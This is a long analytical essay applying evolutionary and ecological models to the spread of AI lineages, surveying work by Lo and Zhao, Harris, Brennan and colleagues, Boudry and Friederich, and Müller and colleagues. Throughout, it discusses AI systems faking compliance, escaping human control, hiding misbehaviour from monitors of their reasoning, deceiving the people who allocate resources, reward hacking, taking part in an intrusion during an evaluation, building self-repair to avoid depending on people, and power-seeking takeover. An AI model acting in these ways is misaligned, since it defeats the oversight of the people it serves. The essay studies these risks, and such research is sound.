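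Whether such a ceiling exists for AI depends on who bears C. Two aggressive bidding agents may drive each other's prices up until their owners lose money and switch them off, so the aggressors bear C themselves. But if agents compete by collecting personal data they don't need, most of the harm falls on the people whose data they take. C is then close to zero for the lineage, and in the game, hawks take over completely when C is no greater than V.

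### Punishment and policing

Punishment works differently from fights between hawks because it can fall on the first aggressor as heavily as on the thousandth. It blocks entry if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose that exceeding its permissions would add 10 percentage points a month to an agent's growth. If customers catch one such agent in four and each agent caught loses 50 points of growth, the expected penalty is 12.5 points, so s is negative and the invader declines from the start. If they catch only one in six, the expected penalty is about 8 points and it spreads. (Where the punishment is complete withdrawal, the outcome turns on a race between spread and removal, which a later section takes up.)

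Lo and Zhao show why a heavier penalty may backfire, even though by the arithmetic it could make up for poor detection. They consider four types of AI system under human control. One is self-directed, and one genuinely complies, which reduces its growth by 10%. A third type fakes compliance and loses 15%, and a fourth escapes human control and loses 20%. Inspectors misjudge the first two types 10% of the time. The penalty is a cut in replication for any system they judge to be self-directed. In the table, a self-directed system that faces no penalty has a growth of 1.

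| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping | Fastest-growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Faking |

Compliance wins only if the penalty lies between about 12% and 56%. Misbehaviour is advantageous below that range, while above it mistaken penalties hurt honest systems so much that systems that spend resources on looking honest overtake them. As a real precedent, Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide it.

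The costs in the table are illustrative, but the formulas behind it show which changes matter most. If inspectors halved their error rate to 5%, the upper limit would disappear and any penalty above about 11% would favour compliance. If faking cost 11% instead of 15%, no penalty would work. Better inspection and harder-to-fake tests therefore do more to keep invaders out than heavier fines.

Constrained AI systems could do some of the inspecting. An agent that handles invoices could report another agent that asks for a password it doesn't need, and an invader would then face a majority working against it when it is rarest. But policing takes effort and protects everybody, including those who leave it to others. Lo and Zhao analyse the same problem among humans who decide which AI systems to support. People who check carefully do extra work that benefits everyone, so selection favours people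 who don't check. Even if checking brings some private benefit, it persists only if enough people already do it.

If policing reduces a constrained lineage's growth by 2% each month, the logistic formula implies that the policing lineages shrink from 90% to 25% of the constrained population in about fourteen years. The population could look as well behaved as ever throughout that time, but it would have lost much of its resistance to a power-seeking newcomer. Policing will last only if something offsets or removes this disadvantage, for example customers who prefer agents that report abuse, or a law that requires every agent to report it.

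### When power brings more power

Aggression in the hawk-dove game becomes less advantageous as it spreads, but power-seeking could become more so. A lineage that has acquired computing power, data and influence can use them to acquire more, so its advantage s would grow with its share. Suppose that s is 0.1 a month while the invader is rare and rises by 0.05 for each ten percentage points of share. The invader then goes from 1% to 10% in 20 months, only slightly faster than the 24 months with a constant advantage. It reaches half after 30 months instead of 46, and then needs only 9 more months to reach 99%, instead of another 46. Because the early growth is so similar in the two cases, someone who fitted a curve to the first year or two of data would badly underestimate the danger.

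Compounding can also create a threshold. If s is −0.05 for a rare power-seeking lineage but rises with its share at the same rate as before, it becomes positive above a share of 10%. The lineage shrinks if it starts at 1% and takes over if it starts at 15%. *The promotion of cooperation by the poor in dynamic chicken games* describes a similar threshold in a hawk-dove game where players accumulate wealth and hawk becomes a better strategy than dove above a certain level of wealth.

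Here variety protects against selection as well as against shared flaws. In a market of fifty small lineages, a newly power-seeking one would start far below the threshold and decline. If one company supplied 30% of all agents, a single update that made them power-seeking would immediately put their lineage well above the threshold.

Compounding also makes early luck more important. In Lo and Zhao's model, humans help AI systems recover from failures and favour those that have served them. A larger human population can restore more systems, which makes serving humans more advantageous to AI lineages and so helps the human population grow. This virtuous loop can also run in reverse. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 random sequences of failures from identical starting conditions, and the virtuous loop prevailed within ten human generations in 52% of them. Two of the runs differed mainly in the number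 of failures in the first generation. In one, five failures slowed the AI population enough for the virtuous loop to become established, while in the other, which had only one failure, the human population declined towards zero.

### Whether diverse communities resist invaders

In 1958 the ecologist Charles Elton proposed that communities with many species resist invaders better than communities with few. A diverse community leaves fewer resources unused and is more likely to contain a natural enemy of the newcomer. If the same were true of AI, a variety of constrained lineages would itself lower s for any power-seeking newcomer.

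Experiments on plants give Elton moderate support. *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (Sheppard, Brian and colleagues, 2026) combined 240 experiments on how native communities affect alien plants. Native species reduced the aliens' performance by about 0.77 standard deviations on average. That figure covers competition, grazing animals and soil organisms as well as diversity, which 48 of the experiments tested. More diverse communities reduced the growth and reproduction of alien plants but had no clear effect on their survival. Competition had the strongest effect, so the presence of established rivals mattered more than their diversity.

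Delavaux, Crowther and colleagues (2023), in *Native diversity buffers against severity of non-native tree invasions*, also report that diversity has a protective effect in forests. *The Relative Growth of Invasive Solanum rostratum Dunal Decreases* reports that the relative growth of an invasive weed fell as the number of competing species rose.

Over large areas, the pattern often reverses, and regions with more native species also have more alien ones. Ecologists call this the invasion paradox. *Global proliferation of nonnative plants is a major driver of insect invasions* attributes it mostly to outside conditions, since a mild climate and varied habitats suit both native and alien species. *Revisiting the invasion paradox* reports that studies of microbial communities have found both positive and negative relationships between diversity and resistance to invasion.

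The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. According to *Scale dependency in native–exotic richness relationships revisited*, most small-scale studies that support Elton recorded the invaders' size, survival or density, while large-scale studies counted the alien species present. A diverse place can therefore receive more alien species even if each one does worse there.

A large, open AI market would probably attract more power-seeking newcomers because it attracts more newcomers of every sort, but each might find it harder to grow. Under Haldane's formula, the chance that at least one takes hold is roughly 1 − e^(−2sn), where s is each newcomer's advantage and n is the number of newcomers, so it depends on the product of s and n. With twenty newcomers at s = 0.05, the chance is about 88%. If greater variety doubles the number of newcomers and lowers s to 0.03, the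 chance rises to about 92%, and if it lowers s to 0.02, the chance falls to about 80%. More variety therefore protects a constrained population only if it reduces each newcomer's advantage by a larger factor than it multiplies their number. Nobody has measured either factor for AI.

### What a larger sample is likely to contain

*Linking disturbance and resistance to invasion via changes in biodiversity* describes two explanations ecologists give for why diverse communities resist invasion. Species that use resources in different ways may leave little for a newcomer, or a community with more species may be more likely to include one very strong competitor that provides most of the resistance. The second explanation is statistical. If each species has a 2% chance of being an exceptional competitor, a community of five has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a community of fifty has a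 64% chance.

The same statistics apply to aggression. If each new AI lineage has a 2% chance of being dangerously power-seeking, five lineages have a 10% chance of including one and fifty have a 64% chance. The average lineage is no more dangerous in the larger group, but the most dangerous one probably is. This matters because, as Lo and Zhao prove, if selection no longer favours aligned conduct at all after human control ends, the population converges on its least aligned type, however rare that type was at the start.

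Under those conditions, adding lineages is dangerous even if nearly all of them are harmless. If selection instead favours constrained systems, the most aggressive lineage declines, and the strongest constrained competitor benefits from the larger sample.

### Differences between AI lineages and invading species

The ecological findings apply best where AI lineages compete for something scarce. If constrained agents already do the bookkeeping for most small businesses at a good price, a power-seeking bookkeeping agent has few customers left to win. But if every constrained agent is a general office assistant, the market would have gaps, such as debt collection, where a power-seeking newcomer could grow without competition. Variety that fills these gaps should help, but fifty nearly identical assistants would add little resistance.

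Established lineages can also help a newcomer. Bulleri, Bruno and Benedetti-Cecchi (2008), in *Beyond Competition*, argue that ecologists should include positive interactions between species when they predict invasions. In AI, open-weight models, shared tool connectors and public prompt libraries let a new lineage start with most of the established ones' abilities. This probably raises s for both constrained and unconstrained newcomers.

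An alien plant has to establish itself in a new place, but a power-seeking AI lineage may arise inside an established one when a developer changes a sentence in the prompt. The new version inherits the old one's customers, so protections that work by keeping newcomers small would have little effect. Established plants also can't turn into the invader, whereas rival AI companies can copy a profitable tactic within weeks. Power-seeking could then spread through the whole market while each lineage's market share hardly changed.

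AI systems also resemble their predecessors less closely than plants resemble their parents. Harris expects that advanced systems may design successors very unlike themselves, in which case a lineage's growth advantage might not last long enough for the logistic curve to apply. People can also interrupt a lineage's growth. A company can withdraw an agent overnight, which is impossible with a weed that has spread across a continent.

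Finally, a lineage's share of the population is a poor measure of the harm it does. Bulleri and colleagues note that most introduced species do little or no damage while a few do a great deal. The Nile perch, introduced into Lake Victoria, wiped out two-thirds of the fish species found only there. A power-seeking lineage that never exceeded 1% of all agents could do serious damage if it controlled payment systems or power grids. A ceiling of 20%, such as the one in the hawk-dove example, would not prevent this.

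## Models of AI systems that shape their own successors

Invasion models take variants as given and describe whether a new one, such as an edited prompt or a newly released model, spreads. A variant's origin matters more if AI systems help to design it. Kenneth Harris of University College London built his theory for that case, in which some usual assumptions of evolutionary biology fail.

Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible. Most do harm, so mutation lowers fitness while selection raises it, and a population settles where the two balance. When an AI system designs its successor, the change is directed and may be very large, and later designs are unlikely to return to the old one. Harris calculates that the number of different programs that fit into a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, although nearly all of them would crash or do nothing.

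In terms of the Price equation, the transmission term may then outweigh selection, and Fisher's theorem gives no assurance that fitness will rise.

Directed variation can also speed up adaptation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, compares three mechanisms. Darwinian evolution relies on selection alone, Lamarckian evolution adds learning that lineages pass on, and agent-directed evolution adds a search for improvements. If learning is fast enough relative to selection, agent-directed evolution takes the fewest generations on average to reach a demanding target and Darwinian evolution takes the most, whatever the lineages' initial shares.

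### A tree of possible programs

Harris starts with a single program that can produce various successors, each with some probability. Those successors can produce successors of their own, so the possible designs form a tree that branches forever. People can't control which successors a program produces, only how much computing power those successors get. A program's fitness is the ratio of its successors' computing power to its own, so a fitness of 2 means that they run on twice as much.

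Suppose program A has a fitness of 1.5 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.0. Program B has a fitness of 0.9 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. If the two start with equal computing power, A's line is well ahead after one generation. B's line overtakes it in the fourth, and after twenty generations B's line makes up 95% of the population.

Harris captures the difference with the lineage exponent, which is the average factor by which a program's whole line of descendants grows per generation in the long run. In the example it is 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B. The average has to be geometric because growth compounds from one generation to the next. A line whose mean fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5 has no net growth, although the arithmetic mean of the two is 1.25.

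A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes all of the descendant's line. It can be lower, and Harris shows that the share of any branch whose exponent has fallen below the first program's eventually shrinks to nothing, a process he calls winnowing.

The exponent describes a line of descent, not a trait. Harris notes that a trait can also spread because programs without it design successors that have it. So power-seeking systems could become more common even if every power-seeking line grew slowly, as long as constrained systems kept producing power-seeking successors.

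### When fitness rises and when it doesn't

The tree structure does not guarantee that fitness will increase. Harris's simplest counterexample is a tree without branches, in which each program has only one possible successor, and that successor is less fit. Fitness falls towards zero, and selection can't prevent this because there is never a second candidate. A capable system might design a less fit successor because, as Harris notes, a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step towards later success.

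He then looks for conditions that rule out such a decline. If every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a successor as fit as itself, long-run growth has a lower bound, but the bound is low. If η is 0.1 and the highest fitness any program can reach is 3, the bound is only 0.3, and mean fitness may swing up and down forever.

A stronger condition, which Harris calls η-locking, requires every program to have at least a chance η of leaving a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself. A company would do something similar if it kept a frozen version of every model it released and ran it alongside the newer ones. If η-locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, the population's mean fitness does converge, to the highest value that any program in the tree can reach or approach.

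The proof compares growth rates. Let the highest reachable fitness be 2 and η be 0.05, and draw a line at 1.95.

1. Locked copies with a fitness above 1.95 multiply by more than 1.95 each generation, and all their descendants stay in the same group.
2. Programs with a fitness of 1.95 or less, locked or not, multiply by at most 1.95.
3. Unlocked programs above the line lose at least 5% of their successors to the locked group, so what remains outside that group multiplies by at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9.
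4. The locked copies above the line therefore outgrow everything else, and their share approaches 100%.

The same argument works for any line closer to 2, so mean fitness must approach 2. Nearly all of the final population are locked copies, which no longer design anything new.

The upper limit on fitness is essential. Without it, a new program can be so fit that it outnumbers all earlier programs, while most of its own successors are useless. Harris constructs a case in which programs of zero fitness repeatedly make up almost all of the population outside the locked share, even though mean fitness grows without limit.

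Convergence doesn't make the population safe either. Even when almost every program is close to the highest fitness, a few others may remain, and they could be dangerous if a single badly misaligned program can cause a catastrophe.

### Deception that adds to fitness

Harris applies the theorem to a population in which fitness comes from both genuine capability and deception of the people who decide which systems get computing power. He assumes that fitness is the sum of the two contributions and that systems pass them on independently, so a deceptive system is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors.

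If capability can contribute at most 3 to fitness and deception at most 1, the highest reachable total fitness is 4. Under η-locking and with bounded fitness, the population's mean fitness approaches 4, which requires both contributions to approach their maximum. Selection therefore favours capability and deception together.

The model assumes that deception is rewarded, so it is unsurprising that deception spreads. The theorem also shows that selection continues until the population is fully deceptive. This would happen even if deception could add at most 0.01 to fitness instead of 1, but it would take far longer. A line with a fitness of 3.01 needs about 1,400 generations to grow from 1% to half of a population in which the rest have a fitness of 3. The same reasoning applies to power-seeking if it adds to fitness in the same way.

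The conclusion depends on the two assumptions about how deception works. If customers often caught and dropped deceptive systems, completely honest systems would be the fittest. If training a system to deceive used up effort that would otherwise make it more capable, fitness might peak at an intermediate level of deception. Harris's model can't show which of these is realistic.

He proposes allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, and keeping fitness bounded. Systems could still exploit flaws in an automated test (reward hacking), but fooling people would no longer give them more descendants.

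Harris presents these conclusions as provisional. The AI systems in his model don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another's behaviour, and they don't adjust their designs to what people do. The tree also excludes merging two codebases or reusing parts of an old system, which software developers do routinely. Because each program's fitness is fixed, the model can't produce a ceiling like the one on aggression in the hawk-dove game, where aggression becomes less advantageous as it spreads.

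### Serving people as insurance

Lo and Zhao instead ask when selection would favour systems that help people. They build on a 2011 model by Thomas Brennan and Lo, in which each individual takes one of two actions and inherits its probability of taking each. All individuals in a generation face the same luck, so bad luck for one action hurts everyone who chose it.

In the AI version, an individual is a fixed amount of computing power running a model, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment. An aligned instance again uses a fraction c of its resources to serve people, while a self-directed one uses that fraction to copy itself. In most cycles, the self-directed instances therefore make more copies. But with probability p, a shock such as a failure of shared weights or infrastructure hits all instances at once, and many survive only if people restore them.

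People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately their help reaches the systems that helped them. If people can tell the two apart perfectly and the systems can't repair themselves, a wholly self-directed lineage dies out at the first shock. A wholly aligned one survives, but it pays the cost in every normal cycle. The fastest-growing lineage mixes the two, and its aligned share is

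p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)R/(2s − 1)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. R is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, divided by the capacity that people provide. The first part of the formula is the value of alignment as insurance. The second part is the help that leaks to self-directed instances, and the third is the protection that a lineage can give itself.

The table applies the formula to a shock in one cycle out of twenty and a service that costs 10% of resources.

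| Accuracy of human help (s) | Aligned share, no self-repair | Aligned share, self-repair at 20% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.74 | 0 | 0 |

Without self-repair, the minimum accuracy in this example is a little above 74%. It rises as shocks become rarer, to about 86% with one shock in fifty cycles and 92% with one in a hundred. At an accuracy of 50%, people help all systems equally and selection favours no alignment at all, however much good the aligned systems do. A system that improves public health may leave more people able to maintain AI systems, but its selfish competitors benefit just as much.

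Self-repair weakens the incentive to serve people. With shocks once in fifty cycles and a service cost of 10%, even perfect accuracy cannot maintain that incentive once the systems can restore themselves at about a fifth of human capacity. When Lo and Zhao let lineages invest in self-repair, selection switches abruptly from serving people to self-reliance as soon as the investment becomes the less costly form of protection. Building up the means to keep running without people is close to power-seeking, and selection favours it here even though it harms nobody directly.

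Rewards in normal times are a stronger incentive than rescue after a failure. Selection favours complete alignment if (2s − 1) times the reward is at least the cost of the service, where s is the accuracy. At an accuracy of 80% and a cost of 10%, a reward of about 17% of normal growth is enough. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals evolve to help relatives when the benefit times relatedness exceeds the cost.

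Selection may favour some alignment, but too little for people to survive alongside a growing AI population. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they chose for illustration, with no self-repair and no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of the draws and enough for human survival in 2.4%. With a reward of 20% of normal growth, the share with enough for human survival rose to 36.4%. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes, partly because nobody has data on how often a failure would wipe out every system that people didn't restore.

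The result also holds only if instances choose independently. If all instances of a lineage act alike, the lineage cannot be partially aligned, so selection favours either full alignment or none. Lo and Zhao show that full alignment then survives only up to a lower level of self-repair than partial alignment does in the original model. Copies of one model running the same prompt may well act alike.

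The assumption that failures are shared is the most awkward one for anyone who favours variety. Suppose that a self-directed instance leaves 1.5 copies in a normal cycle and an aligned one 1.35, and that after a failure people restore only aligned instances, one copy each. A failure that hit every instance at once would eliminate the self-directed ones. But if failures hit each instance separately, in one cycle out of twenty, aligned instances average 1.33 copies and self-directed ones 1.43, so the self-directed instances spread faster. A lineage spread across different data centres and model versions would be safer from common failures, but it would also gain less from behaving well as insurance against them.

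### Choosing between the task and the rules

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses the same framework for agents whose assigned task sometimes conflicts with a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant that receives an urgent request for a confidential document can either send or withhold the document. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy of the agent. Only the copies that took that action reproduce.

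Suppose that the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations. A copy that always completes the task succeeds most often, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. If a fraction f of the lineage completes the task, its average logarithmic growth is a constant plus

0.8 × ln f + 0.2 × ln(1 − f)

A lineage's long-run growth rate is highest when 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.8. The fastest-growing lineage therefore completes the task 80% of the time, as often as the environment rewards it, which biologists and economists call probability matching. An individual copy that follows this mixture succeeds only 68% of the time. A lineage that completed the task 95% of the time would fall behind this one by about 13% per generation.

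Brennan and colleagues compare three ways an agent could settle such conflicts. A task-only agent always completes the task. A fixed linear agent gives the task and the rule fixed weights and chooses by comparing the weighted stakes. A learned agent counts how often people rewarded each action in each type of situation and copies those frequencies, a process Brennan and colleagues call socialization.

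A simulation compared the three lineages across 144 types of situation, in 60 of which people never reward completing the task. The task-only lineage lasted 1.6 generations on average. With the best possible weights, the fixed linear lineage fell behind the ideal by about 7% per generation. After 20,000 generations, the learned lineage fell behind by only about 0.5%, and it had overtaken the fixed linear lineage after about 1,260. The fixed linear agent does badly because its weights are the same in every situation. If it gives the value of the task any weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh a rule that people never want broken.

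The task-only agent wins in a sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, because every copy diverted to following rules is wasted. Brennan and colleagues apply this to an incident in the summer of 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in an intrusion into the company Hugging Face. The evaluation measured the agents' success in only one way. Brennan and colleagues caution that the incident doesn't show how the agents acquired their behaviour.

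The sandbox result limits Harris's remedy. An automated test of task performance removes the advantage of deceiving human judges, but it also removes any reward for restraint that the test doesn't measure. Objective criteria would have to cover conduct as well, for example by automatically recording whether an agent used permissions it didn't need. Misconduct that is harder to record, such as misleading a customer, probably still requires human judgement.

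Socialization can also wear off. If an agent starts undecided and people reward it for following a rule in each of 100 encounters with one kind of situation, its chance of breaking the rule falls to about 1%. Under the learned agent's counting rule, 100 rounds in a task-only sandbox bring that chance back to one half, but only ten raise it to about 10%. Longer socialization takes proportionally more sandbox training to reverse, and an agent that forgets old experience is easier to change. Brennan and colleagues suggest that a fixed prohibition may be better where a single violation could end a deployment, though experience can't correct a mistaken prohibition.

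A lineage that matches its environment can still behave badly. If people reward rule-breaking in a fifth of cases because it's convenient, the fastest-growing lineage breaks the rule a fifth of the time. The results also depend on copies being rewarded or not rewarded together. If the reward is common to all copies only half the time, the best rate of task completion rises from 80% to 88%, and if each copy's reward is independent, always completing the task is best. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks, but they don't claim that deployed language models learn in the same way.

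### Whether starting variety changes the end state

The socialization model gives the clearest case in which starting variety affects only the speed of change. Brennan and colleagues show that selection can have the same effect as learning. If a population contains many lineages, each with its own fixed rate of rule-breaking, and those rates follow a suitable Beta distribution, the population's average rate changes exactly as a single learner's would.

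Two populations of lineages both start out breaking the rule 50% of the time on average. In one, the lineages' rates of rule-breaking are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. In the other, most are between 35% and 65%. After ten rounds in which people reward only rule-keeping, the average is 8% in the more varied population and 33% in the other, and both continue towards zero. The extra variety speeds up the spread of restraint, as it does when the slope in the Price equation is negative.

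This works because both populations contain every possible rate of rule-breaking from the start, even if some are rare. Suppose there were only two lineages, which complete the task in 50% and 90% of conflicts, and people rewarded completing it in 20% of conflicts. By the growth formula, the population would settle at 50%. Adding a lineage that completes the task in 20% of conflicts would change that outcome, but adding one at 95% would not.

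Lo and Zhao prove a general version of this for their own model. Which type wins depends on which types are present, not on their starting shares. In the earlier case where the least aligned type takes over, adding types that are more aligned changes nothing in the long run, and adding a less aligned one makes the outcome worse. But in the first row of the table, where the best aligned share without self-repair is 0.50, a population with only 0% and 10% aligned types ends at 10%. Adding a 50% aligned type raises that to 50%. Whether variety helps or harms therefore depends on what people reward and whether their help reaches the right systems.

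Harris's model treats several starting programs as branches of one imaginary ancestor. Adding another program can raise the highest reachable fitness or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. Under η-locking, the added program changes the final level of fitness only if its descendants can become fitter than those of every other program. They may do so by being more capable or more deceptive.

The models differ most on how much protection a small number of AI systems would give. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can't create a type that nobody has introduced, so keeping dangerous types out at the start keeps them out for good unless a mutation produces one. In Harris's tree, a single starting program may eventually lead to every design that a thousand different programs would have led to, so the protection lasts only until one of its descendants produces a dangerous design. Harris's theory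 doesn't estimate how wide a range of designs a real system's descendants would produce, and a limit on new AI developers would be much less useful if that range is wide.

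## Whether people or the environment do the selecting

Lo and Zhao's results depend on what people reward and how well they can tell AI systems apart, which presupposes that people decide which systems to copy. Researchers who apply evolutionary theory to AI disagree about how far that is true. More lineages give developers and customers more options if they do the choosing. If nobody does, the environment selects among more variants, and the systems that are best at getting copied spread whether or not anyone likes them.

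### AI development as domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that people do most of the selecting. They treat Lewontin's three conditions as a minimum that very different processes can meet. They compare those processes using Peter Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian space, whose dimensions describe how closely a process resembles textbook natural selection. One dimension is how exactly offspring copy their parents, and another is how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they copy themselves without variation, as are empires because they grow without clearly reproducing.

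AI development also differs somewhat from the textbook case. Companies borrow one another's ideas, so lines of descent merge instead of only branching. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, whereas most organisms change by small steps. Above all, people with some foresight decide which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider this foresight the most important difference, because even if the variation were random, the choosers' preferences would still determine what spreads.

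They compare AI systems with domestic animals. The usual test of domestication is whether people control an animal's reproduction. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, and so produced many docile breeds. Most house cats choose their own mates, which is why biologists often regard cats as only partly domesticated. By this test, today's AI systems are domesticated. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

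This is the core of Boudry and Friederich's objection to Hendrycks, who argues from Lewontin's conditions that AI will be selfish. The conditions cover both poodles and wolves, but only selection without a breeder reliably makes animals selfish. Hendrycks treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect the definition, but they think the prediction of selfish AI depends on it.

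They point out that a domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that bred AI systems for lethality would completely control the systems' reproduction. If the domestication argument is right, the question is therefore what the breeders want and whether they get it, rather than what natural selection favours.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make almost the same distinction in their paper on evolvable AI, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. According to the abstract in The Living Library, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction in "breeder" scenarios, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. These correspond to breeder selection and open selection. One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a program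 in which small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, without anyone setting them a goal.

Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research doubt that people who breed AI systems will stay in control of them. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and coat colour, which don't affect whether the animals can escape, but developers breed AI systems for cognitive ability. People control cattle partly because they are cleverer than cattle, so breeding AI systems for intelligence shrinks an advantage that helps people keep control. The researchers illustrate this worry with a diagram in which scores on ability tests rise while control declines.

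In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry replies with the example of chess computers. Programmers have selected these machines for stronger play for decades, and the machines now far outperform every grandmaster but have become no harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from explicit programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The example shows that ability doesn't create a motive. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an office agent with email and passwords has many ways to go beyond its task, and a more capable agent will notice more of them. Whether it uses them depends on whether capability and power-seeking are correlated, which we can't learn from cattle or chess programs.

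The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites the code of a coding agent. The new version's test results largely determine whether it becomes the parent of further versions. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards open selection. Boudry answers that people wrote the tests, which are programming problems from the SWE-bench and Polyglot collections. He is right that people set the criteria, but a test that counts only solved problems gives no reward for respecting a restriction, as in Brennan and colleagues' sandbox.

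### Many breeders or none

Müller and colleagues say Boudry and Friederich wrongly assume central control. Anyone can easily copy and modify open-weight models and agent templates, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They think this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry answers that domestication was never centrally planned. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own, often unconscious decisions, and still produced domestic crops and dogs. He adds that when many breeders want different things, AI systems are less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

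This is the most direct claim about variety in the exchange, and it concerns variety among the selectors. It holds only if the selectors want different things. Dog breeders, for example, wanted herders, hunters and lapdogs. If two hundred AI companies all compete for the highest score on one coding test, or for the most minutes of each user's attention, they act like a single breeder.

Boudry's claim is also about the typical system. Breeding dogs for many purposes kept them from converging, but it produced fighting dogs as well as lapdogs. If the main danger comes from the worst lineage rather than the average one, having a wide range of breeders offers little reassurance.

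Müller and colleagues also argue that selection acts at several stages. A company may select for docility, and then a platform may select for engagement, or an attacker for the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that these are still human breeders pursuing human aims, just as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. That is a fair answer about who is responsible, but it gives no reason to expect less harm. The Price equation has no term for who does the selecting. If a platform keeps copying whichever companion chatbot holds teenagers' attention longest, that trait spreads equally fast whether the platform counts as a breeder or as part of the environment.

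The distinction matters more for remedies, since a government can fine a platform but not an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. This wouldn't require few systems, because one authority could license fifty lineages as easily as two if it could check them all.

### Judging by outward behaviour

In July 2026, PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's essay as a commentary, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, with a reply by Müller and colleagues. They argue that even careful breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by what the systems do rather than how they work inside. Such tests can easily miss a rare catastrophic failure.

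Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk. But he points out that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by looks and temperament while knowing nothing about genes. *The Selfish Machine* makes the same comparison, but also describes breeders who produced potatoes that turned out to be poisonous.

The comparison with old breeders is weak in one respect, because an AI agent can be copied many times. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the flaw. If customers then give copies of the agent ten million tasks, the copies will cause about a hundred disasters, whereas a dog with an equally rare fault might bite one person in its life.

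Variety makes testing harder. An inspector who can run 300,000 test tasks has a 95% chance of finding this flaw if there is only one lineage. With thirty lineages, each gets 10,000 tasks, and the chance of finding the flaw in a given lineage is about 10%. But each lineage then does only a thirtieth of the work, and a flaw in one is less likely to be present in the others. The number of test tasks would have to grow with the number of lineages for variety to bring its full hedging benefit.

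### Whether an AI system has anything to gain

The most obvious way for a system to defeat a breeder who judges by behaviour is to deceive them. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its motives, but object that this explanation assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish and deceptive than the last, without developers ever noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this. Harris's model describes such a build-up, but only by assuming that deceiving people brings a system more computing power.

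Müller and colleagues reply that the origin of deception matters less than its effects. Whether it evolved or came from training, it gives a system leverage over people, which could help the system gain the ability to replicate. Boudry thinks that what looks like deception in today's models is mostly imitation. Models learn from human text, so they write deceitful characters when the context calls for them, just as they profess love in a romance. In biology, deception helps the deceiver's genes spread, and he sees no such feedback for a language model after its release.

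Boudry cites in support the engineer Eric Drexler, whose essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) argues that people's intuitions about intelligence were shaped by biological evolution and mislead them about AI. According to the passages Boudry quotes, selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that must survive. Many products are also loose assemblies of models that run for one task and then disappear, so no lasting individual has anything to protect.

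Drexler's description fits much of current AI development, but a lineage can spread even if no individual in it lasts. In the cancellation agents example, the vendor copied the instructions that kept the most subscribers. If instructions to mislead customers had kept more of them, those instructions would have spread, even though no agent lasted longer than one conversation. Boudry himself says elsewhere that deception reduces an AI system's fitness, because companies retrain deceptive models and select against them in later releases. If so, a system's spread does depend on whether it deceives. But companies can respond only to the deception they detect.

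If selection acts on training procedures, AI products may also vary less than they appear to. Suppose ten companies adopt the same procedure because it produces persistent agents, but it also makes agents take permissions they don't need. Customers would then be choosing among ten products with the same fault. The tangled inheritance that Boudry and Friederich describe would have spread the harmful trait and weakened the hedging benefit of variety.

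In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) explains that organisms have something to gain because they must constantly rebuild themselves or die. Natural selection has given them internal substitutes for selection, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. A language model produces text for people and takes its goals from their prompts. It does nothing to keep itself going, so Heylighen sees no motive for it to compete for resources or dominance.

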